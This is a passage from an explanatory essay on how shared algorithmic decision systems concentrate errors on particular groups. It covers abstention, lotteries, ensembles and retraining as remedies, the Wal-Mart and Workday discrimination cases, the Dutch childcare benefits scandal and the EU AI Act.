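Under the policy, total errors fall from 6,000 to 4,800, but nearly all of the improvement goes to people outside the group. Group members were 19 times as likely as others to be wrongly refused, and now they are 29 times as likely. If the agency instead sent the officers the whole group, they would do half as much work and there would be 1,300 fewer errors.

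Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021). On five image and text datasets, abstaining generally raised average accuracy, but it often widened the gaps between groups and sometimes lowered accuracy for the worst-served group. To explain why, they showed mathematically that, under fairly general assumptions about how confidence varies, abstaining improves accuracy on a group's remaining cases if the model started out right more than half the time, and reduces it if the model started out wrong more than half the time. The benefits model is right about only 40% of the group, so under those assumptions abstaining would make it less accurate on the cases it still decides.

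When Jones and colleagues first trained the models to be about equally accurate for every group, abstaining helped all the groups. Lee, Bu and colleagues proved in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* (2021) that abstaining improves performance for every group if a given score means the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. Both results suggest fixing the model's treatment of the group before adding abstention. A developer who adds abstention first may improve the average and so hide the problem.

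### Lotteries near the cut-off

A lottery can spread scarce places over more people, but it may reduce accuracy. In the partial lottery that Jain and colleagues propose, only people near the cut-off take part. If 1,000 people apply for 250 interviews, the 125 with the highest scores get one automatically, and the next 250 enter a lottery for the other 125.

Suppose three employers share the same ranking. Without a lottery, the same 750 people miss out at all three. If each employer holds its own draw and everyone in it has an equal chance, the 625 people at the bottom still miss out everywhere, but only about 31 of the 250 in the draw do. The number of people with no interview falls from 750 to about 656. Someone just below the old cut-off, who had no chance of an interview, now has a seven-in-eight chance of at least one, while someone just above it, who was certain of three, now has a one-in-eight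 chance of getting none.

Jain and colleagues used Swiss records from 2003 on 78,294 unemployed people to measure how much accuracy is lost when some places are given out by lottery. They imagined a job-training programme with room for a quarter of these people, meant for those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. Choosing the people with the highest predicted risk was right about 63% of the time. Giving out half the places by lottery near the cut-off lowered that figure by about 0.8 percentage points. The drop was small because predictions near the cut-off were hardly better than guesses. In separate simulations with more than two decision-makers, giving up 2% of the expected benefit cut the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20%. Larger lotteries led to disproportionately larger losses.

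A draw can also focus on the people about whom models disagree. In another test, the researchers trained 11 versions of a model, each on a random half of the data. People selected by all 11 got a place, and the rest had a chance that depended on how many versions had selected them. For one type of model, the draw allocated 32% of the places but lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 points for a draw of the same size near the cut-off.

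All these methods help people whose scores are borderline or unstable. They do little for people whom every version of the model places at the bottom with high confidence, as the benefits model may do with much of the group. Where there is enough money for everyone who qualifies, an agency that can identify borderline claims should review them again rather than draw lots.

Jain and colleagues argue that unpredictable human judgment is no substitute for a planned lottery. Nothing ensures that people's inconsistency gives better chances to those with stronger claims, and prejudice often concentrates the bad outcomes on the same groups.

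### Combining several models

An *ensemble* combines the answers of several models into one. Hedden and Raghavan compared three ways for firms to choose among 1,000 simulated candidates, whose true values varied with a standard deviation of 1. Firms could share one score with a typical error of 0.5, use separate scores with independent errors of the same size, or share the average of all the separate scores. Firms hired the best candidates with the ensemble, slightly worse ones with separate scores, and somewhat worse ones still with the single shared score. Each decision uses all the scores in an ensemble, but only one when firms use separate scores.

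Averaging 25 independent scores would cut the typical error from 0.5 to 0.1, but real models' errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.36, the typical error of the average would stay above 0.3 no matter how many models the firms combined.

An ensemble also costs money to build. One firm's model might use a personality test and another's might use social media profiles, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a central developer would find it worthwhile to collect all such data. Firms have a reason not to share information their rivals lack.

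How the ensemble combines its models' answers determines whom it helps. Suppose the benefits agency runs three models, each with a 6% error rate, and pays a claim if any of them approves it. If half of each model's errors are on the same 3,000 people, wrongful refusals fall to about 3,000. But if those 3,000 people all belong to the group, the group's risk stays at 60% while everyone else's falls almost to zero. The rule would also pay more people who don't qualify. If each model independently approved 5% of invalid claims, the agency would pay about 14% of them. A majority vote would avoid most of those payments, but it would refuse a valid claim that only one model approved.

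### Can training prevent shared failures?

Developers often have only one dataset to train models on for many users. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether developers can still produce several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. The answer depends on where the errors come from.

Some errors come from randomness in the training process. Most training programs make random choices, such as the order in which they read the examples, so a second run on the same data can produce a model that gets a person right where the first got her wrong. Let *q* be the chance that one run gets a particular person wrong. Let *ρ* be the chance that two runs with the same random choices, but different samples of data, give her different answers. If *q* is below one half, then for most samples the chance that *k* runs all get her wrong is at most:

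(2*q* + √*ρ*)ᵏ

"Most" here means a share of at least 1 − √*ρ*. If *q* is 6% and *ρ* is 1%, then for at least 90% of samples, three runs will all fail her at most about 1.1% of the time. If three agencies used copies of one model, all three would fail her 6% of the time.

The amount of data needed to guarantee a small *ρ* grows roughly with 1/*ρ*², which is 10,000 when *ρ* is 1%. Training three models on separate samples would take only three times the data, and all three together would then fail her about 0.02% of the time. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend separate samples unless a developer needs a small *ρ* for some other reason. If the developer can't get more data, they suggest splitting what there is. Each model then learns from fewer examples and may be less accurate, but in the idealised case they analyse, the chance that two models trained on separate halves both fail the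 same person is lower than the failure rate usually guaranteed for one model trained on all the data.

Other errors come from gaps in the data, and retraining on the same data doesn't remove them. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to a small group that looks unqualified to anyone who hasn't seen examples of it. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including no one from the group, in which case every model trained on it may reject the group's members. Splitting the sample doesn't help, because a group missing from the whole is missing from both halves. With 5,000 records, the chance of missing the group falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that some increase in sample size is unavoidable in the worst case.

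So retraining mostly helps people whom a model has misjudged by chance. The guarantee doesn't cover someone whom most runs would get wrong, and a model that fails 60% of a describable group is probably failing for reasons that would persist across runs. Developers who know about the group can collect more records from it. Otherwise, they might run several models and find that the models fail on the same people, but not know why.

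### Learning about people the model rejects

A model's choices about who gets a chance limit what its developers can learn. An employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done, so an early mistake about a type of applicant can persist. Hedden and Raghavan regard this problem as perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture.

In a simple simulation, a series of people each chose between two options with unknown success rates, taking whichever had the better record so far. If the option with the higher success rate had a run of bad luck at the start, people stopped choosing it, and nobody discovered the mistake. This happened more often when everyone shared the same records than when separate groups each kept their own, because one group's bad luck did not put off the others.

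A shared model can avoid the trap by raising the scores of candidates about whom it has little information. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of a Fortune 500 company's hiring data in which this method selected a more diverse set of candidates than ranking by estimated quality did, because the estimates for minority candidates were less certain. However, the method requires employers to sometimes interview people who look worse on current evidence in order to improve later decisions. An individual employer may prefer to leave those interviews to its rivals.

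A benefits agency has a better reason to gather such information, since it will make the later decisions itself. It could send a random 1% of all claims to experienced officers without showing them the model's answer. The officers would carefully decide about 1,000 claims, including about 60 that the model had wrongly refused. Those refusals, half of them from one group, might be the first sign of a problem.

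### What knowledge does to responsibility

An agency that could not have known about the group can say that it made a reasonable choice with bad results for some people. Once it has the test results, it is choosing to put 5,000 people at a 60% risk, and it has time to prepare. It could keep paying existing claimants until an officer has confirmed a refusal. HMRC did the opposite with Child Benefit, which left eligible parents to bear the cost of its mistakes. Paying first would mean losing some money to people who don't qualify, but the agency can spread that loss across all taxpayers, while a family has to absorb the loss of its income alone.

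Blaming only those who knew gives an agency a reason not to run a test when the result would create a duty to act. Holding organisations responsible for unequal effects, whether or not they expected them, removes that reason. US disparate impact law works broadly like this, and a comparison of two lawsuits shows that it can matter a great deal whether the decisions had a common source.

### Many managers or one tool

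In the US Supreme Court case *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes et al* (2011), women who were current or former Wal-Mart employees tried to sue for sex discrimination on behalf of about 1.5 million employees. Wal-Mart had left most decisions about pay and promotion to local managers. To sue as a class, the women needed a question whose answer would help resolve all their claims at once.

The Court found none. Bloomberg Law's *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* quotes the Court calling local discretion "a policy against having uniform employment practices". A sociologist testified that Wal-Mart's culture made it vulnerable to bias, but he couldn't say how many decisions bias had affected. Four of the nine justices dissented on this point. The law firm Day Pitney expected the ruling to limit class actions over decisions that did not follow a uniform policy.

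Thousands of managers can share a prejudice, as the employers in the résumé experiment seemed to, without making a common decision that their victims can challenge. The ruling left open whether the women had suffered discrimination, but they would have to prove it in smaller groups or one by one, which few people can afford to do over a missed promotion.

Derek Mobley's case against the software company Workday involves the opposite situation. Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and was rejected every time. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday is not the employer, but in July 2024 the court held that it could be liable as the employers' "agent", according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

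*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, May 2025) let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. Judge Rita Lin treated Workday's AI recommendation system as a unified policy, so evidence about the system could answer for all of them whether it disadvantaged older applicants, even if employers used the recommendations differently. She cited a passage in the Wal-Mart ruling which says that a biased test given to all applicants would provide the common question that the Wal-Mart employees lacked.

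The order also bears on the dispute about risks and outcomes. Workday wanted to limit the group to applicants who had met the minimum requirements for every job and been rejected every time. Lin replied that when applicants seek an injunction, the relevant injury is losing the chance to compete on equal terms, so they need not show that they would have got the job. American discrimination law thus recognises an ex ante complaint when people want to stop a practice, though a claim for damages may require a closer look at what happened to each of them.

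The two rulings are only partly comparable because they applied different standards. The Wal-Mart women had to satisfy the strict rules for a class action, whereas Mobley had to meet a much lower standard for a *collective action*, which people must choose to join. The preliminary certification only allowed notices to go out, and no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

The case has since grown. In June 2026, Lin ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). By September, Black applicants were seeking their own class action (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege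 Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to reject the proposed classes and break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings. Workday says two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also points out that the applicants describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

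If the applicants fared equally badly where the tools were not in use, the tools may not be the cause. But these are applicants' recollections, which can't replace a comparison of actual recommendation rates by age. Workday says the data the parties have exchanged contain no ages, so the comparison may be difficult.

Workday's argument about customisation could matter well beyond this case. Pymetrics also built a separate model for most employers. Applicants might be rejected everywhere because one vendor uses the same method and the same game results, yet struggle to persuade a court that they all faced one policy. The 3,000 wrongly refused members of the benefits group would find this easier, since they could all point to the same model. If officers made the decisions instead, the group's 500 victims would each have a different official to complain about and probably no reason to contact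 one another.

Discrimination law could help Mobley if he proves his allegations, but it doesn't help people who are shut out everywhere and share no protected characteristic, such as Creel and Hellman's Juan.

### Where US policy stands

The federal government has largely withdrawn from this kind of enforcement. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission backed Mobley early in his case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). But in April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion and the Commission's plan to rescind its guidelines go further.

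None of this repeals the laws that Congress passed, and private plaintiffs can still sue under them, as Mobley's case shows. States can also pass their own laws. Since 1 October 2026, a Connecticut law has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

Private lawsuits, however, are a slow way to find errors, because applicants seldom know which tool screened them or how it treated anyone else. When agencies stop looking for unequal effects, finding them depends more on the victims.

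### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

That is roughly what happened in the Netherlands. From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare allowance, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It often demanded the whole allowance back over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution, which left families with debts of tens of thousands of euros.

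From 2013, the authority used a model trained on past cases to select applications for closer checks. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how one of the model's risk factors was whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, which gave non-Dutch parents higher scores. The model was only part of the problem, because officials also singled out people by nationality, the authority applied the repayment rules harshly, and the courts upheld its decisions for years.

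The errors were discovered because some of them were clustered. In 2014, the authority stopped payments to more than 200 families who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. Many of them went to one lawyer, Eva González Pérez, who saw that the authority was treating them all the same way. The National Ombudsman criticised that treatment in 2017. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament then kept pressing for documents. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

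If the same number of errors had fallen on unconnected families across the country, each parent might have kept believing that she alone had made a mistake with her forms. Even with connected families, it took three years to get from the Eindhoven suspensions to the Ombudsman's report, and three more to get to the inquiry. HMRC, by contrast, changed its process within weeks. A pattern makes errors easier to notice, but someone with the power to correct them must also be willing to investigate.

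Knowing the pattern also helped the government compensate victims, up to a point. It could offer a standard €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim without first calculating that parent's losses. Working out larger individual losses took years, and no payment could restore a lost home or a broken marriage. A benefits agency that foresees which claimants its model will fail can prevent most of this harm by having people decide a few thousand cases.

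### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 tries to make organisations look for such failures in advance. Under the Act, most AI systems used to recruit staff, or used by public authorities to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, count as high-risk. Developers of a high-risk system must assess its risks, check their data for possible biases and design the system so that people can oversee it and override its output. Where appropriate, their instructions must describe how well the system performs for the specific groups it will be used on. Before using a high-risk system, a public authority must also identify which groups it is likely to affect and how it might harm them.

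The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

Under these rules, the benefits agency would have to look for groups like the 5,000 and plan for human oversight. If it skipped the assessment, it could not use ignorance as an excuse. But the Act sets no maximum for a group's error rate or for the gap between groups. If the agency found and documented the 60% figure, it would still have to decide whether the risk was acceptable, subject to the EU's separate discrimination laws.
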